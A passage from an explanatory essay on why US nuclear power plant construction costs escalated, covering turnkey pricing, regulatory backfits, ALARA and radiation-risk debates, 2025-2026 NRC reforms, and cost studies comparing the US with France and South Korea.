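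Montgomery and Quirk count 13 turnkey reactors, including two subsidised ones that Westinghouse sold before Oyster Creek. The two manufacturers charged $1.25 billion for them. Using a later AEC cost study, Montgomery and Quirk estimate that the reactors cost $2.33 billion to build, 86 percent more than the price. They call the estimate an educated guess, but correspondence with company executives also suggests a combined loss of around $1 billion. Oyster Creek sold for $91 million and probably cost about $170 million.

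According to a common account, General Electric sold Oyster Creek as a loss leader. Its engineers expected to lose money on the first plant, learn from it, and break even after three. Westinghouse had to match the price, and utilities then mistook the turnkey prices for the real cost of a reactor. Montgomery and Quirk doubt this last claim and see no sign that the manufacturers knew something their customers didn't. Westinghouse blamed its overruns on soaring labour costs, falling productivity, licensing and the environmental movement, all of which became serious only after the companies had stopped offering turnkey contracts.

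They suggest instead that the manufacturers were paying for a demonstration. Utilities worried about whether large reactors would work, and the manufacturers stood to gain most from showing that they did. Once utilities were satisfied, it made sense for them to carry the risk of rising costs, because a regulated monopoly could usually pass an overrun on to its customers. A manufacturer would have had to charge a large premium to cover the same risk. Utilities also had reasons to pay a little extra for a reactor, such as depending less on coal and avoiding air pollution.

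This seems right about the manufacturers' motives, but it understates the buyers' responsibility. General Electric stopped selling turnkey plants in June 1966. Resources reports that the company blamed sharply rising site preparation and construction costs, which it expected to cause losses on its existing orders. In its annual report, published early in 1967, the company acknowledged that commitments made "to win customer acceptance" were still reducing its earnings. The president of the National Coal Association pointed out that coal was therefore more competitive than the turnkey prices implied. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was correct. Utilities still ordered about 30 reactors in 1967.

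Almost all of the new orders made the utility pay for overruns, yet the cost estimates for 1966 and 1967 seem to have been based on the turnkey prices. For reactors ordered in 1966, the average initial estimate was $125 per kilowatt and the eventual cost was about $240. Part of the difference was due to general inflation, and nobody in 1966 could have known how high inflation would be.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's comparison

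Quoted prices for nuclear plants reached their lowest point in 1966, when the Tennessee Valley Authority chose reactors for its Browns Ferry site in Alabama. The authority estimated that a nuclear plant would cost $116 per kilowatt and a coal plant $117. Including fuel and other running costs, it expected nuclear electricity to cost 2.40 mills (0.24 cents) per kilowatt-hour and coal electricity 2.90 mills. That November the physicist Alvin Weinberg said that reactors ordered during the year would make electricity for 25 percent less than coal plants.

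A small rise in the nuclear plant's construction cost would have eliminated its advantage, though. Both plants had the same construction cost in the comparison, so nuclear power's only advantage was half a mill per kilowatt-hour in running costs. At an 80 percent capacity factor, that saves $3.50 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. If the owner's yearly capital charge is 12 percent, roughly what a private utility might have paid, $3.50 covers only $29 of extra construction cost per kilowatt. A nuclear plant that cost $145 per kilowatt to build would therefore have had no advantage.

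Costs changed by about that much within a year. By late 1967 quoted prices for nuclear equipment had risen by perhaps 30 percent, according to Resources. In June the Tennessee Valley Authority said that its total cost of nuclear power had risen 15 percent and that the choice between nuclear and coal was "about a standoff". It then ordered one plant of each kind. A 15 percent rise would only bring nuclear power from 2.40 mills to 2.76, still less than the old figure for coal, so the estimated cost of coal power must also have fallen since 1966.

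The AEC was slow to catch up. In March 1968 it commissioned its first published estimate of capital costs, which came to about $135 per kilowatt for a 1,000 MW plant. Montgomery and Quirk point out that the estimate used an unrealistically low interest rate, no inflation, and a poorly defined plant design. It was lower than utilities' own estimates at the time. The AEC's next study, in June 1969, put the cost at $250, and by January 1971 its estimate was $350.

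### Large reactors before anyone had run one

Utilities also expected reactors to become cheap as they got larger. The reactors they were planning in 1967 averaged about five times the size of those then running. Montgomery and Quirk's figures show that no reactor larger than 265 MW entered commercial service before 1968. By then, utilities had ordered about 50 reactors in two years, most of them several times that size.

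Some evidence suggested that bigger plants cost less per kilowatt. A chart published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows construction costs, adjusted for inflation, falling from about $500 per kilowatt for a 100 MW reactor to between $150 and $200 for reactors of 500 to 800 MW. But the chart covers plants that entered service up to 1971, and most of the large ones were turnkey plants. It probably used the prices that utilities reported, in which case some of the apparent saving from size was the manufacturers' losses.

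Larger plants also broke down more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that coal, oil and nuclear units of 300 MW and above were significantly less reliable than smaller ones. The magazine Rain reported that through 1976, reactors under 800 MW had an average capacity factor of 64 percent, and those over 800 MW only 50 percent. At those capacity factors, a large reactor has to cost 22 percent less per kilowatt than a small one to match its capital cost per kilowatt-hour. Utilities had assumed capacity factors of 70 to 80 percent when comparing reactors with coal plants, but only six of the 48 commercial reactors had averaged 70 percent or better.

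The comparison isn't entirely fair to the large reactors, which were newer and still had faults to work out. A large unit of any kind could take two to four years to run reliably. Reactors eventually became much more reliable, but only long after utilities had begun buying large ones in bulk.

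## How safety rules and licensing raised the cost of a plant

As utilities built and ran their first large reactors, the AEC and later the NRC learned more about how these plants could fail and asked for extra equipment, closer checking and longer reviews. The extra equipment was the most visible of these, but it probably cost less than the disruption that came with it.

### Equipment, rework and paperwork

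During the 1970s, builders strengthened plants' main structures against earthquakes, added restraints to stop broken pipes from whipping around, and put barriers between duplicate safety systems so that a single fire or flood couldn't disable both. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an article from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, quotes the energy analyst Charles Komonoff on these changes. According to an industry group he cites, they roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour per unit of capacity over the decade, and tripled the design work. Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, estimated that the volume of materials grew by only 25 to 50 percent between the early 1970s and 1980. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but together they suggest that labour and engineering grew faster than concrete and steel.

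Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, reports that a plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 needed 1,267,000 by 1978, although electronics were improving fast. One reason was that regulators prohibited multiplexing, which lets many sensors share a wire.

The regulator could require changes, called backfits, in plants already approved, under construction or running. These were much more disruptive than requirements builders could plan for in advance. An engineer who knows that a pipe has to pass through a beam can design an opening for it. If the beam is already in place, workers have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers have to reroute the pipe, which may then get in the way of something else. Other crews wait in the meantime, and a nuclear site could have up to 5,000 workers. Much of the work also had no fixed scope, so utilities paid contractors their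 costs plus a fee, which gave them little reason to economise.

Government auditors listed 23 changes by 1974 at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee that required workers to tear out and rebuild something or add something new. According to Crawford, the plant was supposed to open in 1973 and cost $300 million, but it opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. Such changes can't explain the whole increase, because consumer prices roughly doubled over those eight years and growth in electricity demand had slumped.

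IFP also cites a 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, who lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours redoing work. Rework made up less than a quarter of the lost time. Backfits probably caused some of the waiting too, but so did ordinary bad management.

Regulators also wanted proof that builders had done the work correctly. At an ordinary power station, if two components got in each other's way, the crew would move one. At Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times. The owner could trace every safety-related circuit to the crew that installed it and the reel its wire came from. One estimate puts quality control at 23 percent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and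 41 percent of the cost of its structural steel, even though the reinforcing steel in that concrete is the same material that other builders use. Many manufacturers don't bother to qualify for nuclear work, so those that do face little competition.

One remedy was to settle the design before building started. In the 1990s the NRC introduced a single licence for building and running a plant, based on a complete design. IFP thinks this backfired at two plants in Georgia and South Carolina. Parts of the approved design turned out to be very hard to build, and every change to it needed several more levels of approval.

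### What delay costs

All of these things take time, and a utility pays interest on everything it has spent so far. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion. The owner spends the money evenly over n years, borrows it at 10 percent, and pays nothing back until the plant opens. If each year's spending falls on average in the middle of the year, the debt at opening is:

debt = ($1 billion ÷ n) × 1.10^0.5 × (1.10^n − 1) ÷ 0.10

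| Building time | Spending per year | Interest by opening | Debt at opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $200 million | $281 million | $1.28 billion |
| 12 years | $83 million | $869 million | $1.87 billion |

The slower plant costs 46 percent more for the same concrete, steel and labour. Part of this gap reflects inflation, because lenders charge more interest when they expect to be repaid in dollars that are worth less. If inflation is 6 percent, the real interest rate is a little under 4 percent, and the slower plant costs about 15 percent more in constant dollars.

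The cost of a delay also depends on when it happens. If the owner finishes the plant in five years and then waits a year for permission to run it, the wait adds $128 million, or about $350,000 a day. A year's wait before the owner has bought anything adds almost no interest, so it mattered a great deal that the operating licence came late.

A long project faces more rule changes, which delay it further. But regulators weren't responsible for all of the interest that built up during construction, since some utilities had slowed work on purpose.

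### Courts, hearings and new requirements

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC interpreted it narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider effects such as hot water discharged into a bay unless someone at the hearing raised them, and the AEC relied on other agencies' judgement of water quality. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's approach "makes a mockery of the Act". The court required the AEC itself to weigh environmental costs against benefits in every case, including plants already under construction. The AEC accepted the ruling and rewrote its procedures, which held up licences for many months.

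The ruling also affected safety rules. In January 1972 the AEC opened a hearing on how much radioactive material reactors could release in normal operation. It suspended the hearing in May to write an environmental impact statement and resumed it in November 1973. The NRC did not issue the decision, *Numerical Guides for Design Objectives and Limiting Conditions for Operation*, until 1975, four years after the AEC had proposed the rule.

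The intervenors in that hearing included a group of utilities, General Electric, the state of Minnesota and a coalition of reactor opponents. An intervenor is a person or group that joins a hearing as a party, with the right to present evidence and question witnesses. These intervenors produced 4,172 pages of transcript in about 25 days, plus thousands of pages of written testimony. Opponents also contested individual plants, where they could intervene before the construction permit and again before the operating licence. Even if they lost, the delay could cost the owner months of interest.

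Meanwhile, the agencies increased the number of regulatory guides from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Each guide describes a method the staff will accept for meeting a rule. A company may propose another method, but it then has to persuade the staff to accept it. The count is only a rough measure of the burden, since some guides recorded what good builders already did and others meant redesigning a safety system.

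After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC ordered another round of changes, which added an estimated 10 percent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 percent to its material cost. Plants already under construction had to make these changes too, and crews installed material much more slowly in 1980 than in 1979. The NRC also began to require evacuation plans for the surrounding area, a requirement that later helped local opponents keep the Shoreham plant in New York from opening.

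### The regulators' case

Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, argues in *Safe Enough?* (2021) that reactors had grown faster than engineers' knowledge of how they fail. The early record supports him. According to IFP, designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Further study showed that severe earthquakes were possible in much more of the country than previously thought. The same thing happened with tornadoes after a company applied to build in a tornado-prone region.

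In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the plant's control cables while checking a foam seal with a candle, and the plant shut down for a year. Crawford uses the story to show that risk analysts can't foresee everything, but it is also a good argument for barriers between duplicate cables.

A regulator who discovers a hazard after construction has started must either require an expensive backfit or accept a plant with a known weakness. France usually left its designs alone. The head of the French utility recalled that when engineers had a good idea, the answer was "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing." This kept costs down, and it works well if the original design is sound. American regulators in the 1970s were reviewing many different designs and had less reason to assume that each one was sound.

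### Devanney's argument

Knowledge of new hazards can justify new rules, but it doesn't explain when regulators should stop. Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on a reactor design of his own, argues that they had no reason to stop at all. Crawford's article is a readable summary of his book, *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. The argument goes like this:

1. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, so every dose does some harm.
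2. Regulators concluded that operators should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limit. This rule has no floor.
3. A measure counts as reasonable if a plant can pay for it and still compete. Regulators can therefore absorb any cost advantage that nuclear power gains.

If this is right, nuclear power can never be cheaper than its competitors, and nobody has much reason to invent a cheaper reactor.

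Devanney thinks the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation harm is false because cells repair broken DNA, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received at once. He cites Albert Stevens, whom doctors injected with plutonium because they thought he was dying. Stevens lived for more than 20 years afterward and died of heart failure at 79. He received 64 sieverts (6,400 rem) over that time, and a tenth of that would have killed him if he had received it all at once. One case is weak evidence about cancer risk, and Crawford notes that Devanney sometimes interprets the larger studies differently from the researchers who did them.

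The evidence on whether low doses of radiation cause cancer is weak on both sides. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so a few extra deaths from radiation are almost impossible to detect. In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC accepts that DNA repair complicates the link between dose and cancer risk, but finds no agreed threshold below which radiation is harmless. It cites an analysis concluding that any such threshold is no higher than 1 rem, which is below the 5 rem that workers may receive each year.

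Devanney's larger argument doesn't depend on a threshold, because the model he would use instead of LNT also has some risk at every dose, though far less at low ones. LNT could make rules much too strict, but it can't make them limitless, because it assigns only a small risk to a small dose. In a 2022 report on how to value radiation doses, the NRC multiplied a cancer death risk of 0.00058 per rem by $9 million per life, which comes to about $5,200 per rem. Sparing a thousand people a thousandth of a rem each is then worth $5,200 in total. If LNT overstates the risk tenfold, the right price is $520.

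The NRC's 1975 rules on keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) set targets for the yearly dose that one reactor's normal releases could give any member of the public. For the whole body, these were 3 millirem (thousandths of a rem) from liquids and 5 from gases, compared with a general limit of 500. Owners had to meet the targets whatever the cost. They had to reduce doses further "when, and only when" the yearly cost of more equipment was less than the value of the dose it prevented among people living within 50 miles. Neither requirement depended on what the owner could afford, though Devanney claims that under ALARA, "The criteria is: can you afford the reduction?"

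The NRC set that value at $1,000 per man-rem. A man-rem is one rem to one person, or one millirem to each of a thousand people. A filter that costs $100,000 a year therefore had to prevent more than 100 man-rem, or 0.1 millirem for each of a million people. Published values ran from $10 to $980, and the $1,000 came from a participant in the hearing who had chosen a figure just above that range. The NRC called it an interim measure, but in August 2026 it was still in the text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

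For other decisions, the NRC raised the value to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022. The increase mostly reflects inflation rather than tighter regulation. In 1975, $1,000 bought about as much as $4,400 did in 2014, the year whose prices the NRC used for the $5,200 figure. The 1975 decision also loosened parts of the original proposal. The AEC had wanted to limit doses to the skin and thyroid to 5 millirem, but the NRC settled on 15 because the evidence showed that 5 was not practicable.

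Devanney is wrong about the rule for normal releases, but he has a better case about how it was applied. The NRC now concedes that decisions about dose gradually stopped taking account of what was reasonable, and that people came to expect any available reduction "without further consideration". It also found that companies' own spending benchmarks were generally well above its official value, perhaps because an inspector might penalise a company for doing too little but never for doing too much. As recently as 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abolish ALARA on the grounds that the rule required only reasonable measures.

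The 1975 ALARA test compares the cost of a measure with the radiation dose it prevents, without considering the price of coal. Many expensive requirements also had little to do with ALARA. Two of Crawford's main examples are the ban on multiplexing and the requirement to prepare for an instantaneous, complete break in a main coolant pipe, which Devanney considers impossible. Both concern accidents, while ALARA mostly concerns doses from normal operation.

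IFP points out that every country has adopted ALARA, as has the US Navy, and that South Korea and China have built reactors quickly without large overruns. Devanney replies that nobody knows what those reactors would have cost without ALARA, and that a Korean company unhappy with a ruling can complain to someone close to the president, who controls the regulator. This is plausible, but it weakens his case against ALARA. If the harm ALARA does depends on who controls the regulator, the rule itself isn't what made American reactors expensive.

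Prices also rose for inputs that the NRC didn't regulate. Ordinary concrete products, for instance, went up faster than general inflation. Heikkilä's 2025 thesis, *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin ja -aikatauluihin*, compares reactors of the same type at Hinkley Point in England and Taishan in China. The English reactors have a much higher overnight cost, largely because of labour and commodity prices. The comparison is between countries rather than decades, and Heikkilä also thinks regulatory differences matter, but it shows how much costs can differ for the same basic design.

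Even very light regulation might not make reactors as cheap as Devanney expects. He says nuclear electricity once cost less than three cents a kilowatt-hour and could again. Vernon, a blogger on energy technology, calculates that a plant built in under six years at $2,000 per kilowatt would still have to sell its electricity for more than 5.4 cents a kilowatt-hour to break even. That construction cost is a quarter of the overnight cost of the recent reactors in Georgia. The Navy has built reactors for 70 years, reuses its designs and often controls its costs, yet its nuclear ships have always cost more than conventional ones.

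The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024) criticises supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation had any significant effect on cost, and the backfits alone make that denial hard to defend. Devanney is more convincing about incentives than about ALARA. The NRC gets no credit for approving a plant but takes the blame if something goes wrong. It charges applicants close to $300 an hour for its reviews, so it loses no money when a review is slow. Officials in that position may well ask for more than a cost test would justify, whatever they believe about low doses of radiation.

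Rules were also hard to loosen. In 1990 the NRC tried to stop regulating materials that would give no individual more than about 1 millirem of radiation a year. Citizens called for the commissioners to resign, five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the NRC suspended the policy.

### The rules since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to overhaul its regulations, aiming to raise US nuclear capacity from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050. The NRC had to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model of radiation risk and the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to consider fixed dose limits instead. The order described both LNT and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis" (Zhang, 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

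The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In July, the NRC proposed removing ALARA from all its regulations too. The agency kept the linear model because it had found nothing better, and it rejected a purely fixed limit because no dose has been proven safe. Under the proposal, workers could still receive up to 5 rem a year. Employers would have to train anyone likely to receive more than 0.1 rem and monitor anyone likely to receive more than 0.5 rem, but would no longer have to keep reducing doses. They could reject a further precaution by showing that it would cost too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold. The 1975 rules took a similar approach to normal releases.

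In July the NRC expected to finish the change within months, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). The change was not yet final in late August, when Brumfiel (2026) reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry $9.53 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's roughly 95 reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year, a trivial sum for a nuclear plant. *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, by Epstein, claims that developers spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per plant on unnecessary features because of ALARA. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because existing plants already have their shielding and a new design could save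 more. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters he expects little change at existing plants but thinks companies designing small reactors could move faster. Still, if ALARA had been the main reason for high costs, the NRC would probably have estimated larger savings from abolishing it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry's safety record, sees no technical or practical basis for the change. Nuclear professionals are also divided. The American Nuclear Society, their professional association, has complained that companies minimise radiation doses when they should weigh costs against benefits. But it also published *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, which warns that courts are likely to expect cost-benefit analysis from the NRC and could overturn decisions made without it.

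Other reforms deal more directly with delay and the ratchet. A January 2026 rule set several NRC regulations to expire a year later, and some future regulations will last no more than five years unless the NRC extends them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates*. In April the NRC (2026) deleted provisions specifying the environmental findings required in a licensing hearing. In July it proposed to limit its environmental reviews, the kind that the Calvert Cliffs ruling had forced on the AEC.

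In March 2026 the NRC issued TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about two years after the company applied. TerraPower chose the old two-step process, so it still needs an operating licence.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that the government is weakening nuclear safety and the NRC's independence to get electricity for data centres. The NRC's proposal gives this some support, since it lists global competition in artificial intelligence among the reasons for urgent action. The objection is weaker on radiation, because the general dose limits would stay the same, although companies could apply for higher ones case by case, and the NRC kept the linear model even though the president had called it unscientific. The concern about independence has more support. The NRC defended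 ALARA in 2021, then proposed abolishing it five years later on the president's instructions, without claiming that the science of low doses had changed.

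## What construction records show about the causes of rising cost

Backfits, inspections and late licences clearly made reactors more expensive, but it is much harder to say how much of the increase they caused. Economists and engineers have tried to estimate their share from the costs of individual plants, first within the United States and later across countries.

Nobody disputes that reactor costs rose. Montgomery and Quirk report that reactors entering service in 1972 cost an average of $217 per kilowatt, and those entering in 1976 cost $560. General prices rose 67 percent from 1968 to 1976, so even if all of that inflation had come after 1972, the real cost of a reactor would have risen by more than half. Later plants cost far more. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) puts the overnight cost of Turkey Point 3, completed in 1972, at about €600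 per kilowatt in 2010 money, and that of Shoreham, completed in 1989, at about €8,500.

Most industries get cheaper with practice. Analysts measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the cumulative amount built doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the cumulative amount, then:

learning rate = 100 × (1 − 2^(−b))

Projections for nuclear plants usually assume a learning rate between 1 and 10 percent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a rate of minus 115 percent from the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Cost rose by a factor of 2.15 with each doubling of cumulative capacity, or about tenfold over three doublings. The rate comes from a curve fitted to cost and cumulative capacity, so it includes the effect of everything else that changed while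 the fleet grew and doesn't show that practice made builders worse.

Average costs across many designs could also rise even if a few designs became cheaper, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard reactor designs with more than 8 GW each. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, so the American record can't isolate the effect of building the same plant repeatedly.

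Both of these studies use data from *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007). A busbar cost is the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, fuel and operation. Koomey and Hultman calculated it for 99 reactors and compared the results with projections for new ones, some of which looked suspiciously low. Their figures are a good check on forecasts, but they don't show how much each cause contributed to the increase in costs.

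### Regressions on American plants

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, analysts including Mooz, Komanoff, and Paik and Schriver tried to separate the causes with regressions. A regression finds the combination of factors, such as size, location, date and the builder's experience, that best predicts what each plant cost. But nobody has a good measure of how strict the rules were for a given plant. Analysts can use the date of the construction permit or a count of regulatory guides instead, but in the same years reactors were getting larger, wages and interest rates were rising, and suppliers were overloaded. With so few plants, a regression can't reliably separate the effects of these changes from the effect of stricter rules.

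According to Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, most of the American studies, including Komanoff's, attribute rising costs to the growing complexity of reactors. As manufacturers gained experience they designed bigger plants, which took longer to build and needed closer monitoring by the regulator. If that is right, some of the extra regulation resulted from what the industry chose to build, and counting it as a separate cause would be misleading.

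Montgomery and Quirk decided against running a regression in 1978 because they thought the sample was too small and the sites too different. By their count, 52 reactors entered commercial service from 1968 to 1976. Thirteen were turnkey plants, whose prices were well below what they cost to build, so only about 40 cases were usable.

Montgomery and Quirk wrote a history instead, and it gives regulation a larger role than most later work does. They mainly blame bottlenecks for the period up to 1970. The number of reactors between permit application and commercial operation rose from 12 at the end of 1965 to 60 at the end of 1968, which strained the manufacturers, the builders and the AEC's staff. After 1970, they think the biggest factor was general changes in licensing that intervenors had brought about, such as environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. The order of events fits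 this account. But they didn't put a percentage on either cause, and the backlog kept growing, to 141 reactors in 1974, so bottlenecks may have mattered for longer than they suggest.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel had more data 35 years later. Their regression has 128 observations from the United States and France, with each pair of French reactors counted as one. Cost and construction time affect each other, since a utility can pay extra to finish sooner, so they estimated the two together and used expected growth in electricity demand to isolate the effect of time. This assumes that a utility expecting more demand will build faster, and that its expectations don't directly change the cost of the work. The second assumption is questionable for a boom in which every utility expected demand to grow and all of them were competing for the same welders.

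In the study's main model, a plant that takes 10 percent longer to build costs about 20 percent more, even excluding interest. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plants took about 31 percent longer than the other variables would predict, which implies a cost increase of about 69 percent. The study found no effect of the accident on cost beyond the effect of the delay. Adding a measure of nuclear patents to the model halves the estimated increase to about 34 percent, so the estimate is too sensitive to the choice of variables to be quoted as the cost of regulation.

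A simpler comparison in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) gives a much larger figure. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke argues that the premium reflects physical rework and redesign because overnight cost excludes interest. But overnight cost also includes the supervisors, guards and equipment rental that a half-idle site still has to pay for, whatever caused the delay. Some utilities had slowed construction because they were short of money or customers. The later plants were also larger, and their builders paid higher wages. The 2.8-fold increase is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much the accident and the rules that followed it raised the typical plant's cost.

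Costs also varied widely among plants that had the same regulator. Catawba 2 and Hope Creek, both completed in 1986, cost about €2,000 and €6,250 per kilowatt. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and still took only six years, at $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive plants of the period cost nearly $11,000. Regulation explains some of this spread, because new rules reached plants at different stages and raised costs more for those already half-built. But the threefold difference between Catawba 2 and Hope Creek probably also has something to do with who built them.

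### Equipment, labour and supervision

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 items in the government's cost estimates for one type of plant, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These cover whatever supports the work, such as engineering offices, supervision on site, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The materials, equipment and labour that go into a physical part of the plant are counted as direct costs.

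Pielke lists the 72 percent of the cost increase that went to supporting work as evidence about regulatory changes during construction. The figure doesn't identify who made that work necessary, though regulatory changes certainly accounted for some of it. In 1988 the government put the proliferation of safety rules and standards at the top of a long list of causes. The list also included drawings that reached the site too late, managers preoccupied with inspections and with state hearings on whether they had spent prudently, and low morale.

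Construction accounts can record delays with different causes in the same way. Suppose ten pipefitters spend a day waiting for an approved drawing. The accounts will show 80 hours of labour, plus some time for a supervisor and an engineer, whether a new rule required another review, the company hired too few engineers, or the company feared the inspector and added a review that no rule required.

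The causes also multiply each other's effects, so even perfect records wouldn't show a single correct share for each. Suppose a plant should take 10 million hours of labour. New rules alone would raise this to 15 million, and poor management alone would raise it to 16 million. Together they would raise it to 24 million, because a badly run site copes worse with changes. Of the 14 million extra hours, the rules alone would have caused 5 million, bad management alone would have caused 6 million, and the other 3 million need both. Regulation's share is 36 percent if those 3 million hours are attributed to management and 57 percent if they are attributed to the rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues divide such overlaps using logarithms, a reasonable convention that would give 46 percent here.

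They applied this method to the containment building, whose dimensions they could get from published drawings. From 1976 to 1987 its design stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because workers installed steel about 40 percent more slowly and concrete about 50 percent more slowly. Productivity fell across the construction industry, but it fell five to six times faster in nuclear work. Between 1987 and 2017 the cost rose mainly because of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, which can cool itself without pumps in an emergency. Air has to circulate between the steel shell and the concrete around it, so each has to stand on its own, and the steel is five times as thick as before. Most of the increase since 1976 came in this second period.

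Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspectors and quality checks interfering with work on site. About another 30 percent came from research and development, including the new design. The rest came from declining performance on site that the researchers could not tie directly to safety rules, such as crews running out of materials and tools.

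This is probably the best available estimate of regulation's effect, but it is rough, because the researchers had to judge from patents, papers and worker surveys how much of the slowdown to assign to each cause. Direct spending on the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant. The 30 percent leaves out any influence of safety rules on the new design, and any loss of morale from constant rule changes, so people who blame overregulation can fairly argue that the true share is higher. But making regulation the whole explanation would require reassigning a lot of the slowdown to it, because much of the lost time came from ordinary disorganisation.

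### France

Other countries built similar reactors under different institutions, and France should be a useful comparison. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) calls the French programme arguably the most successful in any industrialised country, and credits centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation. But he subtitles the paper "a case of negative learning by doing", meaning that costs rose as the builders gained experience. The state utility, EDF, hadn't published the cost of each reactor, so he estimated costs from its yearly investment spending. He concluded that reactors installed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much as those from 1974, after adjusting for inflation.

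In 2012 the French state auditor published what EDF had actually spent on its 58 reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used these figures and found that cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of only about 1.5 between the first and last units, while American costs rose sevenfold by the same comparison. This weakens the case for blaming the technology itself, which would be stronger if French costs had more than tripled, as earlier figures suggested.

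Grubler, Koomey and Hultman object that the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that construction really cost €83 billion, not €73 billion. The objection is fair for the total, but it affects the trend only if the missing money went disproportionately to later reactors. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel obtained the engineering costs from EDF and added them. In their data, costs rose by a factor of about 2.4, from €920 per kilowatt for Tricastin 3 and 4 in 1980 to €2,200 for Chooz 1 and 2 in 2000. That compares two particular pairs of reactors, so it isn't directly comparable with the factor of 1.5, but an increase by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.5 seems most likely.

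French costs therefore rose much less than American ones, but they still rose, even though the French regulator rarely interfered with a design once building had begun. The increases came mostly when EDF moved to a larger and more complex model. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of a similar design, but that reactors with better safety records cost more, and that larger reactors cost more per unit of capacity. That last result contradicts Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who found that a 10 percent increase in size lowers the cost per kilowatt by about 5 percent. French reactors grew in a few big steps, each with a new design, so the effects of size and novelty may be impossible to separate.

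### South Korea and the argument over global costs

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus extended the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all ever built. They concluded that the United States was an outlier and that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results.

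South Korea is their best case. Pielke gives the figures in 2010 dollars. Kori 1, an imported Westinghouse reactor begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. Costs then fell to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, and rose to between $1,762 and $2,061 for the latest ones. The latest reactors also took 72 to 79 months to build, compared with 50 to 58 previously, partly because of a scandal over parts certification.

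Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national nuclear utility, with no independent audit. Declines elsewhere come mostly from small early demonstration plants, which were very expensive and are a poor guide to later ones. In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues note that the original paper gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. They suspect that some weren't finished and that the utility supplied estimates for those. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online, in answer to a complaint about secrecy,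 but outsiders still can't check what the Korean utility reported.

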